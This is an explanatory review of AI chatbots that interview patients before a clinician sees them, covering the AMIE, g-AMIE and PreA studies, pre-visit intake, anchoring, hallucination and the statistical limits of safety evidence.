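# AI tools that talk to patients under a clinician's oversight: safety, approval and responsibility

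## The consultation, the AI tool and the case for supervised use

Some clinics now have an AI system interview patients before a clinician does. The patient answers questions in a chat window at home, and the software turns the exchange into a summary of the complaint, a list of conditions that could explain it, or a draft treatment plan. A clinician then sees the patient or reviews the draft, and decides on care. The newest systems run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and replies in ordinary language.

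*Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps* (Shryock, 2026) describes a typical service, which Tampa General Hospital and the company K Health intend to open in Florida in early 2027. K Health's AI will gather each patient's history and symptoms, and physicians from the hospital's medical group will then treat the patient by video or refer them onward. The partners present the service as a response to the shortage of primary care, which the state's health department reports in all or part of 66 of Florida's 67 counties. Some in the industry want to go much further. *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) quotes a wearables executive on "completely autonomous self-driving doctors". Supervised use is more modest because a clinician stays between the software's work and the patient's treatment.

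### The steps of an urgent-care visit

Suppose a 58-year-old woman books an urgent-care appointment about a cough that has lasted three weeks. The clinician first takes a history, asking about the cough, past illnesses, family, living circumstances and everything she takes, prescribed or not. She says the cough is dry, she has never smoked and she started a new blood-pressure tablet two months ago.

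The clinician uses these answers to form a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the complaint. Hers might include a viral infection that is clearing up, a side effect of the tablet (some blood-pressure drugs cause a dry cough), asthma and, lower down but more serious, pneumonia or a tumour. The clinician also looks for signs she cannot report, by listening to her chest and measuring the oxygen in her blood. The clinician then proposes a management plan, which covers tests, treatment and follow-up and might include an X-ray and a different tablet.

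The clinician then has to explain all this. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) says clinicians should share the working diagnosis and how uncertain it is. The visit ends with follow-up, which includes "safety-netting", the British general practitioners' term for telling the patient what to do if the problem persists or gets worse. Unclear advice at this point can leave the problem unaddressed, according to *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a summary report*.

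Real visits are less orderly than this. Clinicians gather information, revise the list and gather more, and they often begin treatment before they are certain. Treatment also provides information. If the cough stops some weeks after the change of tablet, the tablet was probably the cause. A gap in the history therefore affects the later steps. A clinician who never hears about the new tablet leaves its side effect off the list, orders tests for other conditions and has no reason to change the prescription.

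### Where an AI tool can act

An LLM can take part in any step of the consultation that consists of an exchange of words, which excludes the physical examination. In these steps, safety depends heavily on who receives the output. With a patient-facing tool, the patient reads or hears the output directly. A clinician-facing tool gives its output to a professional, who can discard a bad suggestion before anyone acts on it. One conversation can produce output for both the patient and the clinician, and two related systems from Google divide it between them differently.

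Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) with 100 adults who had urgent-care appointments at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit. The software works through five phases:

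- Intake covers basic facts and the main complaint.
- History taking has no fixed script. AMIE generates each question from its current diagnostic hypotheses and the gaps in its information.
- Diagnostic validation adds questions that help to separate one candidate diagnosis from another, and ends with a summary that the patient can correct.
- In the assessment phase AMIE presents possible diagnoses, in tentative wording and with disclaimers, as matters to discuss with the clinician.
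- The wrap-up leaves room for the patient's remaining questions.

The treating clinician received the transcript and an automatic summary that included the list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also generated a full management plan, but the researchers kept it for later comparison and did not give it to the patient or the clinician.

The other system, guardrailed-AMIE (g-AMIE), is more restricted. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built it and tested it with patient actors in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. g-AMIE takes a history but must not give individualized medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis specific to the patient's situation or a recommendation specific to the patient's needs, such as a drug, test, referral or change of habits. A separate software component checks every reply for such advice before the patient sees it.

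After the conversation, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard medical record in four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what someone has observed or measured), assessment (the diagnosis or a list of possible diagnoses) and plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads the note alongside the full transcript, edits it, and either authorises the message or chooses a follow-up consultation.

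| Step | AMIE in the Boston clinic | g-AMIE with patient actors |
|---|---|---|
| History | AMIE asks; the clinician gets a transcript and summary | g-AMIE asks; the physician gets a transcript and note |
| Differential diagnosis | Patient and clinician both see a list | The physician sees it first, the patient only after authorisation |
| Examination | The clinician's task at the visit | Outside the text conversation |
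| Management plan | On request, the patient sees next steps to raise at the visit; the full plan goes to neither | The physician edits and authorises a draft |
| Explanation | AMIE answers questions in the chat; the clinician explains at the visit | The patient gets a message once the physician has authorised it |
| Follow-up | The clinician's task | Part of the draft plan, or a consultation with the physician |

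With AMIE, the woman with the cough might read, several days before anyone listens to her chest, that her tablet or a tumour could explain her symptoms, and she might stop the tablet on her own. AMIE's disclaimers change the wording of this list of possible causes, but she is still reading a list fitted to her own symptoms. With g-AMIE, she would read none of this until a physician had looked at the case, but she would also go without an answer in the meantime.

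Software that questions patients is older than LLMs. Early symptom checkers automated rules that physicians had written for nurses on telephone lines, and later ones such as Ada calculated the probability of each disease from a curated medical knowledge base, according to Naved and Luo's *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems* (2024). Those programs mostly asked structured or multiple-choice questions and used content that people had written and reviewed, whereas a patient can describe her problem to an LLM in her own words and receive replies that no physician has seen.

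### Why an LLM can be fluent and wrong

Developers build an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a very large body of text until it can generate similar text. In post-training, they adjust it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate well. The model becomes fluent by learning the regularities of language, but many facts follow no such regularities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays as an example. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, but a model with little or no data on that person can still produce a plausible date. They prove that pretraining leads to such errors even if the text contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training could in principle correct this by rewarding "I don't know".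 But the usual tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so developers who tune a model for high scores end up rewarding guesses. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text at all. They reject the common explanation that LLMs err because they are "merely autocomplete", since human speakers also produce one word at a time.

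A fabricated statement, often called a hallucination, is a false statement that an AI tool presents as fact. Its tone gives little warning, since most of the wrong answers that *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined were stated without hedging. Post-training can add a further distortion, because human raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes this effect and also reports a proof by other researchers that no LLM can avoid fabricated statements on every possible input. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would state no falsehoods, as Kalai and colleagues observe, but it would be useless in a clinic. Developers can make fabricated statements rarer, but someone still has to check for the ones that remain.

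Some errors are harder to find than others. If the summary wrongly describes the woman with the cough as a former smoker, a clinician can catch the error by comparing the summary with the transcript. But if the tool wrongly tells her that her tablet never causes a cough, the clinician can catch the error only by knowing the pharmacology.

### The argument for supervised use

Developers, researchers and hospitals tend to defend supervised use one point at a time. Together, these points form an argument with six premises. The argument is a reconstruction of the assumptions needed to defend supervised use, and none of these parties has to accept it in this form.

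1. A pre-visit conversation, in which an AI tool collects the history or prepares the patient before the clinician joins, helps both patient and clinician.
2. The conversation rarely harms the patient.
3. A clinician checks the result and catches what is wrong.
4. An authority has approved the tool for this role.
5. Someone who is able to prevent harm answers for it.
6. The patient knows about the AI and can refuse it.

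The conclusion is that a clinic may let such a tool talk to its patients.

Any risk from using AI tools to talk to patients needs a benefit to justify it. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) make the developer's case that such tools could widen access to medical expertise and give physicians back time with their patients. Tampa General and K Health add that physicians will start each visit informed and that patients will not have to repeat themselves. These expectations come from parties with a product to offer, but the mechanism is plausible, since the National Academies' committee had already warned that short visits can leave the clinician with an incomplete history.

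Low risk and a good check can partly stand in for each other, because a clinician has less to catch when the conversation goes wrong less often. But the check also has to come in time. A clinician who reads the transcript on the day of the visit can correct the record but can't undo what the patient did in the days before, such as stopping a tablet or cancelling the appointment because the chat was reassuring. Brodeur and colleagues covered this gap by having a physician watch every conversation live and speak with the patient straight afterwards. A service without that arrangement relies much more on the claim that the conversation is safe by itself.

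"Check" is also ambiguous, since it can mean approval before release, live monitoring or a later audit. The popular phrase "human in the loop" is even broader. In TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* (2026), it means only that patients should talk to a clinician after taking advice from a chatbot. That arrangement doesn't stop bad advice from taking effect, so it cannot support the third premise.

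Approving a tool does not ensure that a clinician checks its output. An authority assesses a product against its intended use, the purpose and users that the manufacturer declares. Clinicians do the checking afterwards, case by case, in whatever time the clinic gives them. An authority may assume that a clinician will read every summary, but on a busy afternoon the clinician may not, even though the product and its paperwork are unchanged. A tool can also have official status with no clinician involved. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* includes five symptom checkers that their makers had registered with the British regulator as Class I medical devices, the lowest risk class, while the terms of use denied that the tools were designed to give diagnosis, advice or treatment. Registration by the maker is weaker than approval, but neither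 ensures that a clinician is checking. Nor does a clinician's supervision mean that a tool is approved. A physician watched throughout the Boston patients' use of the tool, but under a research-ethics committee's permission for a study, which is not permission to market a tool.

Even an excellent check only reduces the number of unnoticed errors, and doesn't settle who is responsible for those that remain. In Boston the physician who supervised the chat was never the clinician who treated the patient. The supervisor could stop a conversation and correct errors in it, while the treating clinician made the decisions with the transcript and summary available. When the treating clinician was a resident, a doctor still in training, the senior physician overseeing the final plan did not receive the transcript. Suppose the woman's summary had omitted the new tablet and nobody had noticed. It would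 be unclear who was responsible, because the supervisor had a chance to catch the omission, the resident relied on the summary, the senior physician oversaw the plan, and Google built the software.

Vedadi and colleagues stipulate that the overseeing physician "retains accountability". This is clear enough as a design rule, but it is fair only if the physician has the information and time to find the error. The fifth premise therefore requires someone who can prevent the harm, not merely someone named on the record.

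The sixth premise is easy to satisfy in research but harder in ordinary care. Every Boston patient gave written consent, after an invitation stating that refusal would not affect their care or their access to it. A clinic that builds the AI interview into its booking process has to offer patients another way to book, and if that means a much longer wait, they have little freedom to refuse.

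## The conversation with an AI before the clinician joins

The argument for supervised use starts from the premise that a pre-visit conversation helps both patient and clinician. Clinics had reason to believe this before LLMs existed. Many already ask patients to fill in a form or talk to an intake nurse before the appointment. Li, Tauseef and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans*, cite earlier work in which patients who did so were more engaged, less anxious and more satisfied with the visit. A clinic considering an AI tool should therefore compare it with a form or a nurse, as well as with no preparation.

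### What counts as a pre-visit conversation

Some pre-visit tools only collect the patient's history for the clinician. Others also prepare the patient, for instance by explaining what might be wrong or suggesting questions to ask.

Triage is a different task because it determines how urgently someone needs care and where they should go. In the Boston clinic, staff had ruled out emergencies before anyone invited a patient to chat with AMIE. Note-taking software, often called an ambient scribe, drafts a record of the conversation between clinician and patient but does not interview the patient. People get independent medical advice when they describe a symptom to a general chatbot at home, and they may do this without booking an appointment or telling a clinician.

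In practice these tasks overlap. A patient may mention crushing chest pain to a tool meant only to take histories, and the tool then has to send them to emergency care. A tool that lists possible diagnoses five days before the visit also comes close to giving independent advice, at least until the appointment.

### Why clinics and developers want it

The usual reasons for having an AI talk to patients first are short visits and too few staff. Brodeur and colleagues cite a worldwide shortage of primary care physicians and burnout among those who remain. Rao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PCP-Bot*, add the burden of documentation, which leaves physicians and patients less time to talk. An intake nurse can adapt her questions to the patient's answers, but the clinic may need her elsewhere. A web form costs little to send, but long forms tire people. Developers hope that a chatbot can combine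 the nurse's flexibility with the form's low cost. Li, Gross and colleagues (2024), who studied what walk-in patients thought of intake chatbots, describe the purpose as an exchange of information that streamlines the visit and supports patient-centred care.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in China in which many patients bypass primary care and go straight to a hospital specialist, who sees them without a referral. Chinese hospitals received 4.26 billion visits in 2023. A chatbot in such a hospital stands in for the primary care doctor these patients didn't see. The Boston clinicians were seeing established patients of their own clinic and could look up their records, so the same tool could add much more in a Chinese hospital than in the Boston clinic.

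### How AMIE conducts the conversation

AMIE keeps working notes throughout the five phases of the conversation, from intake to wrap-up, and updates them as the patient answers. The notes contain a summary of the patient, the current differential diagnosis, any missing information and a draft management plan. Google built this version on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose LLM, without further training on medical material. Its clinical manner comes from separate instructions for each phase, which the developers revised after feedback from clinicians and after practice conversations with AI-simulated patients.

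At intake, AMIE would establish the age and complaint of the woman with the three-week cough. In the history phase, its notes might list a lingering infection as the most likely cause and record that it doesn't yet know what medicines she takes. After asking about them, it would move her new blood-pressure tablet up the list of possible causes. During diagnostic validation, it would ask questions that help distinguish a side effect of the tablet from asthma, such as whether the cough began after the first dose and whether she wheezes at night. Once she had checked its summary, AMIE would move to the assessment phase and name the tablet as one possible cause to discuss with the clinician.

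In the wrap-up, the patient might ask whether to stop taking a medication. AMIE keeps answering questions, and sometimes revises its assessment, until the patient ends the chat. Because the patient largely decides what this phase covers, it is hard for a developer to test in advance.

Brodeur and colleagues also examined AMIE's working list after each turn of the conversation, using Gemini as the grader. After the first turn, the list was much more accurate in successful conversations than in unsuccessful ones, and further questions improved it only in the successful ones. AMIE's confidence rose during both kinds of conversation and was not associated with accuracy. The researchers compare this to premature closure, in which physicians settle on a diagnosis too early. Clinicians therefore can't use AMIE's confidence to judge whether its list is accurate.

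### The study at Beth Israel Deaconess

The study ran from April to November 2025, and its entry conditions affected the results. Patients had to be adults with a single complaint who were already registered at the clinic, were enrolled in its online portal and had English listed as their primary language. They also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervising physician watched by screen-sharing. The researchers excluded patients known to be pregnant because of the ethics board's constraints, and those with mental health complaints because no one had validated AMIE for such complaints. They paid each patient $25, and raised this to $50 when recruitment was slow.

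The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent-care visits in those months. Of the patients invited, 140 agreed by telephone, 114 started the chat and 100 completed it. Of the 14 who did not finish, seven had technical trouble or departed from the protocol, and system failures stopped another five. The other two had booked for one reason but wanted to discuss another, involving pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. Excluding such complaints at booking evidently doesn't keep them out of the conversation, so a service has to be ready for them.

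Ninety-eight of the 100 patients then attended their appointment, and the analysis covers these. They were younger than the clinic's usual patients: just over half were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of all urgent-care visits. The supervisors noticed that older patients needed more time, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had long lists of medicines and illnesses. A careful history could help these older patients most, but the study provides relatively little evidence about them.

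**Safety.** Seven internists took turns supervising the chats. They were to stop a chat if they saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, marked distress caused by the interaction, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They stopped none of the 100 conversations, but that is too few to rule out uncommon harms. Supervisors added something on three occasions. One clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, a form of safety-netting that nobody would have been there to provide in an unsupervised service. Another asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as if it were still to come.

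The supervision also influenced what patients reported. They knew a physician was watching, and they filled in the survey after that physician had answered their questions and corrected any errors. Their attitudes to AI improved and stayed better after the visit, but fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it appeared honest and trustworthy.

**Diagnosis.** Eight weeks after each visit, three study physicians worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's chart without seeing AMIE's output. Two of them then judged whether AMIE's list had included that diagnosis or a very close match. It was among the first seven candidates in 88 of 98 cases (90%), among the first three in 73 (75%) and in first place in 55 (56%). In 52 cases, though, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so the reference was often the judgement of the treating clinician, who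 had received AMIE's list before the visit. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect the list's influence on the clinician. Accuracy was also high in the 46 cases that a test did confirm, and this result is more convincing.

A panel of internists compared AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and its management plans with those of the treating clinicians, without knowing which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the lists or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and more cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE kept more possibilities open and proposed a less economical work-up because it could not see the patient's record or examine anyone. The clinicians could do both, and they also had AMIE's transcript.

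The blinding was imperfect. Raters offered a guess about the origin of the lists in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about seven in ten of their guesses. AMIE's lists were usually longer, which would have revealed their origin, so the comparison used shortened lists. It therefore doesn't measure the quality of the full lists that the patient and clinician saw.

**Use by clinicians.** The treating clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. In 16 of those 60, they had no chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. How often they read it before the other 38 visits is unknown. AMIE ran outside the clinic's record system, and research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it, which sometimes took too long. Better software could fix this delay. Some clinicians also disliked receiving the material outside their usual preparation time, because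 they had to review the same patient twice.

When the clinicians did read it, they called it helpful in 33 of 44 surveys and somewhat harmful in one. In interviews, ten clinicians who had seen the most study patients said that AMIE let them verify a history instead of gathering it from scratch. They compared the summaries to those of a third-year medical student. They also said that patients arrived with their account already organised, which left more of the visit for counselling. The reviewing physicians mostly agreed about the quality of the histories and rated the medication history inadequate in only one case.

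All this makes a benefit plausible, but the study could not measure one because every patient used AMIE, with no comparison group. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge that the design does not support numerical claims about efficacy compared with the usual workflow. After 50 conversations, the researchers also switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash to cut delays. They expected little loss of performance, but the headline figures combine results from patients who used either model. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed many of the researchers. One of the two physicians who judged the diagnostic matches had been a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam say that larger studies with controlled comparisons will follow.

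### A randomized trial in two Chinese hospitals

Tao and colleagues did have a comparison group. Their chatbot, PreA (short for "pre-assessment"), runs on a small OpenAI model and interviews patients by text or voice on a phone. After about nine turns of questions, it writes the specialist a report with the history, one to three possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment recommendations. The researchers developed PreA with patients, nurses, community health workers and physicians from 11 provinces, and froze the software before the trial began.

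Between February and April 2025, researchers approached people in the waiting rooms of two teaching hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned 2,138 patients or accompanying relatives to use PreA alone, use it with a staff member's help, or go without it as a control group. The analysis covers 2,069 of them, who saw 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone, which was meant to prevent them from copying it into their notes. For the control group, the report gave only the patient's age and sex.

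Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used PreA without help from staff and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it, a reduction of 28.7%. Help from staff made no difference to the length of the consultation, which suggests that patients could manage the chatbot by themselves. But the consultation is only part of the time that patients and specialists spend.

| Average minutes per patient | PreA alone | No PreA |
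|---|---:|---:|
| Patient chats with PreA | 3.51 | 0 |
| Specialist reads the report | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 4.41 |
| Specialist's total | 3.39 | 4.48 |
| Patient's total | 6.65 | 4.41 |

The reading time for PreA is an average over both chatbot groups, and the totals are simple sums. By these totals, the specialist saves a little over a minute per patient. A specialist who sees 28 patients in a shift would gain about half an hour if all of them used the tool. The specialist also spends only 15 seconds on a report that contains a history, possible diagnoses and proposed tests, which is enough time to take in the main points but hardly enough to check them.

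On five-point scales, specialists' ratings of how much the report helped them also rose, from 1.73 to 3.69, and patients' ratings of how easily they could communicate rose from 3.44 to 3.99. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, warns that these ratings may overstate the benefit, because patients knew whether they had used the chatbot and any structured report will seem more useful than a note of age and sex. He considers the consultation time, which came from platform and hospital records, the most robust of the main results. He also notes the commercial interests behind PreA. WeChat AI, part of the Chinese company Tencent, provided technical support and computing resources, and the developers are discussing licences.

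### What a shorter visit is worth

The consultations in this trial were already short. Basu cites a review of 67 countries in which average consultation times ranged from under one minute to more than 22, with the shortest in overloaded health systems like the one in this trial. He thinks a further cut is not obviously good. He also says the time saved partly reflects work shifted to patients, who now answer the questions before they enter the room.

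The second complaint seems to me the weaker one for this particular trial.

Patients of the participating specialists already waited about 34 minutes, so three and a half minutes on a phone was little extra burden. A service that requires a long chat at home on a computer is a greater burden.

Basu's first point is harder to answer, because the value of the saved minute depends on what was left out of the visit. The patient lost nothing if the specialist only skipped asking when the pain began and the report was right, but a less thorough examination or explanation would be a loss that consultation times can't reveal. Patients who used PreA rated their doctor as more attentive (3.87 against 3.36), which is evidence against such a loss, although they were not blinded. Tao and colleagues did not check diagnoses against an independent standard or count repeat visits and adverse events, so the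 trial cannot show whether the shorter visits made care worse.

Specialists probably used some of the time saved to see more patients. Those in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, while similar colleagues outside it saw 24.8. The specialists weren't randomly assigned to take part, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. Seeing more patients helps a hospital with full waiting rooms, and it helps people who would otherwise have waited longer or gone home. The Boston clinicians described a different benefit, more time for counselling. A clinic can use the time that the chatbot saves for either purpose.

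A tool can save more time when it recommends tests before the patient sees a physician. Consultmed's *AI assistant slashes waiting times in a busy Shanghai children's hospital* (2024) summarises a randomized trial with 626 children, in which an AI tool questioned the parents and recommended initial tests before they saw a physician. The median wait for the doctor fell from 21.8 to 8.8 minutes, and the whole visit from 110 minutes to about 40. Such a tool influences care before a clinician has seen the child, and a wrong recommendation can lead to an unnecessary test. The account comes from a company's website, so it deserves less weight than the PreA paper.

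### Whether a chatbot beats a form

PreA's control group had no preparation, so the trial doesn't show whether a paper form would have helped as much. Li, Tauseef and colleagues made that comparison with 45 patients at a walk-in clinic near Toronto. All the patients believed they were chatting with software. Thirteen received a fixed questionnaire, 16 talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4, and 16 talked to a medically trained person who typed the replies. Each version had to cover the same 15 questions. The researchers judged whether each answer was clear, detailed, informative and relevant.

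After any follow-up questions, 79.7% of answers to the questionnaire were satisfactory, compared with 88.2% of answers to the chatbot and 92.1% of answers to the human. Only the difference between the questionnaire and the human was statistically significant, although the chatbot's advantage over the questionnaire came close (p = 0.085). When asked about current medicines, an important question for someone like the woman with the cough, 54% of patients gave a satisfactory answer to the questionnaire and 94% to the chatbot. The groups were so small that a few patients could account for much of this gap.

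The chatbot was weak at following up. When a first answer fell short, it asked again in 8 of 37 cases, while the human did so in 22 of 41. It did worst with unclear answers, letting 19 of 20 pass. For example, if a patient says she takes "the pill", the clinician still doesn't know which pill. The chatbot's model is several generations old, and AMIE is instructed to look for such gaps, so newer tools may do better. The study measured how well patients answered, but did not examine whether the visit afterwards went better.

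Rao and colleagues tested a later step, the summary that the clinician receives. Their PCP-Bot, based on ChatGPT-4o, interviews people by voice. Researchers without medical training acted out ten invented cases in 30 conversations, and ten physicians rated the summaries. The ratings averaged close to 4 out of 5 for usefulness, relevance and readability. The physicians found the tool as a whole only moderately useful, scoring it 61 on average, while the people playing patients scored its ease of use at 97 on average. Physicians preferred longer summaries but rated summaries as less relevant when the patient had talked more, which suggests that the tool had trouble picking out what mattered from a talkative patient. The preprint has not passed peer review, and because researchers played the patients, the study can't show whether real patients would be as cooperative.

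### Preparation before an operation

Before surgery, the diagnosis is usually known, and preparing the patient mostly means explaining and reassuring. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* describes a randomized trial at Fudan University Shanghai Cancer Center with men about to have their prostate removed for cancer. An AI system collected their questions, about 13 per patient, and produced personalised answers for the 138 men in the AI group. The other 130 received the usual communication.

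Afterwards the median anxiety score, on a scale from 0 to 21, was 3.5 in the AI group and 6.5 in the control group. Physicians, who did not know which group a patient belonged to, reported a lower workload with the AI group. Their conversations with those patients averaged 10.8 minutes, compared with 19.4 minutes in the control group. The article prints "months" for the second figure, evidently by mistake. These results come from a conference abstract, which leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge them.

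Clinicians may also have reviewed the answers, according to what appears to be a copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Tundra Space. If so, the time they spent must be subtracted from the nine minutes saved, and the trial would support the use of AI-written explanations checked by a clinician, rather than a chatbot that answers patients directly. Still, this is the best evidence in this group that preparation by AI can make patients feel better, and it comes from a setting where the tool did not have to guess at a diagnosis.

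### Whether an early list of diagnoses misleads

AMIE and PreA both name possible diagnoses before the clinician has met the patient. This could lead to anchoring, the tendency to hold on to an early idea and give later evidence too little weight. Several of the Boston supervisors' concerns, including overreliance by patients and clinicians, relate to this risk, and the study's results give some reason for concern. AMIE's first choice was wrong in 43 of 98 cases, and in ten cases the right diagnosis was missing from its list. In 57% of surveys, clinicians who had read the output thought that the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did, but the survey cannot show whether those changes were for the better.

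Defenders of the list can reply that clinicians also anchor without AI. Physicians form their first hypotheses early and often interrupt patients within seconds. A list of seven possible diagnoses may remind a clinician of a condition they would otherwise have missed. If the clinician had already put the woman's cough down to a virus, seeing "tablet" on the list could correct that. PreA's developers also tried to reduce anchoring by giving the evidence for and against each diagnosis, though a specialist who reads for 15 seconds may not reach it.

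Tao and colleagues looked for signs of anchoring in the specialists' notes. They trained a program to tell notes written after a PreA chat from notes written without one, and the program did barely better than chance. They also found no significant differences in the history, examination, diagnoses, tests or treatments recorded. They took these results as strong evidence that specialists were not simply adopting the chatbot's content.

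The evidence is weaker than that, because if PreA usually proposes what the specialist would have concluded anyway, notes from specialists who copy it will look much like notes from specialists who think for themselves. Copying would do harm in the few cases where PreA is wrong, and a comparison of whole groups of notes can easily miss those. PreA's reports explicitly contradicted the notes in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, but many notes were missing, and agreement can mean either that both were right or that one followed the other. Basu would rather researchers directly measured when clinicians adopt, change or reject the tool's diagnoses.

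Patients can also anchor on the AI's advice. *Directional AI Advice*, a working paper on a large field experiment at a Chinese hospital, describes a chatbot that routinely cautioned patients against medicines before their outpatient visit. The researchers worry that patients bring this advice into the consultation, where it competes with the doctor's judgement. A registered trial, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, has a similar design. It sends some patients a chatbot link with their appointment confirmation. The trial involves 210 physicians, some of whom see no patients with the link.

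A patient's anchoring can also worsen the clinician's. Suppose AMIE tells the woman that her tablet is the likely cause. She may then talk mostly about the tablet and not mention that she has lost weight. The clinician reads "tablet" on the list, hears a story that fits it and treats the two as independent evidence, although both come from the same chat. The Boston clinicians liked patients' coherent accounts, which save time, but the details that don't fit are often the ones that lead to a rarer diagnosis.

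A clinic could avoid part of this by using the tool only to take the history, or by holding back the list of diagnoses until the clinician has formed a view, much as g-AMIE holds it back from the patient until a physician authorises it. Clinicians would give up something useful, since of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 valued the diagnostic suggestions and 56 valued the history. But the evidence for collecting the history is stronger than for naming diagnoses early, and a clinic that starts with the history takes on less risk.

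Chitla, Cui and Li (2026), in *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, have registered a trial in China that compares three groups of physicians' visits: those that follow the usual routine, those with an AI summary of the history, and those with the summary plus a proposed diagnosis and plan. The researchers will compare each final diagnosis with an expert's and record whether the physician used, edited or discarded the draft. The registration, last updated in January 2026, contains no results, and the researchers plan only about 50 visits per group. If the proposed diagnoses lowered accuracy from 90% to 80%, there would be ten wrong diagnoses instead of five, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

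## What makes a medical conversation with an AI safe or unsafe

The argument for supervised use assumes that the conversation rarely harms the patient. Safety here depends on how often conversations harm patients and how severely. A tool that causes one patient in fifty an evening of worry is safer than one that persuades one patient in a thousand to stay home during a heart attack.

Studies of AI tools report diagnostic accuracy more often than safety, which is harder to measure. In Boston, AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was often wrong, but this probably didn't harm most of those patients, because a clinician saw them within days. A tool can also be accurate and unsafe. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service with written cases. In some of them, the chatbot correctly identified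 diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The physicians who set the standard had judged that the patient should go to an emergency department.

Ratings of empathy and satisfaction are an even weaker measure of safety. Patients can judge whether a chat was kind and clear, but their ratings can't account for questions the AI failed to ask, and they may like a reassuring answer even when it is wrong.

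### How a conversation can cause harm

The woman with the three-week cough and the new blood-pressure tablet could come to harm in at least six ways.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| False statement | The tool tells her that daily ibuprofen is safe with her tablet, although the combination can damage her kidneys. |
| Omitted question | The tool never asks whether she has coughed up blood, so nobody hurries the X-ray. |
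| Under-triage | She has become breathless at rest, and the tool advises her to wait four days for her appointment. |
| False reassurance | The tool tells her that a cough in a non-smoker is almost never serious, and she cancels the visit. |
| Needless alarm | The tool presents lung cancer as a likely cause, and she pays for a scan she doesn't need. |
| Misunderstanding | The tool suggests asking the clinician about the tablet. She takes this as advice to stop it, and her blood pressure climbs. |

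Under-triage and false reassurance often occur together, but a tool can recommend the right appointment in such reassuring terms that the patient skips it.

Each of these errors does harm only if the patient or a clinician acts on it before someone corrects it. The share of errors that cause harm depends on how long the patient waits for the visit and how good the check is. Omissions are the hardest errors to correct because the transcript contains no wrong statement to notice. They also seem to be the most common serious error. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of AI advice on clinical consultations, found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and most were omissions of something the patient needed.

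### What 100 uneventful conversations can prove

The Boston supervisors stopped none of AMIE's 100 conversations. To see how much this proves, let *p* be the true chance that a conversation leads to some unwanted event. If conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no event in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

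Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 100 conversations without an event, the bound is 3%. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 3 in 100, and few people would call the upper end rare for a serious harm. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without an event. The Boston clinic would need about 14 years to collect that many at its rate of urgent-care visits during the study, even if every patient took part. If one event occurred, the requirement would rise to about 47,000 conversations.

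The bound also covers only the event the researchers counted, for the same software and similar patients. In Boston, that event was a supervisor stopping a chat, not harm in the following days. The researchers switched models halfway, so the bound for each model alone is about 6%. Developers replace models every few months, much faster than one clinic can collect 30,000 conversations, and a new model can introduce new errors. Evidence about rare harms therefore has to come from many clinics at once or from a substitute for real patients.

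### People with a chatbot, and the chatbot alone

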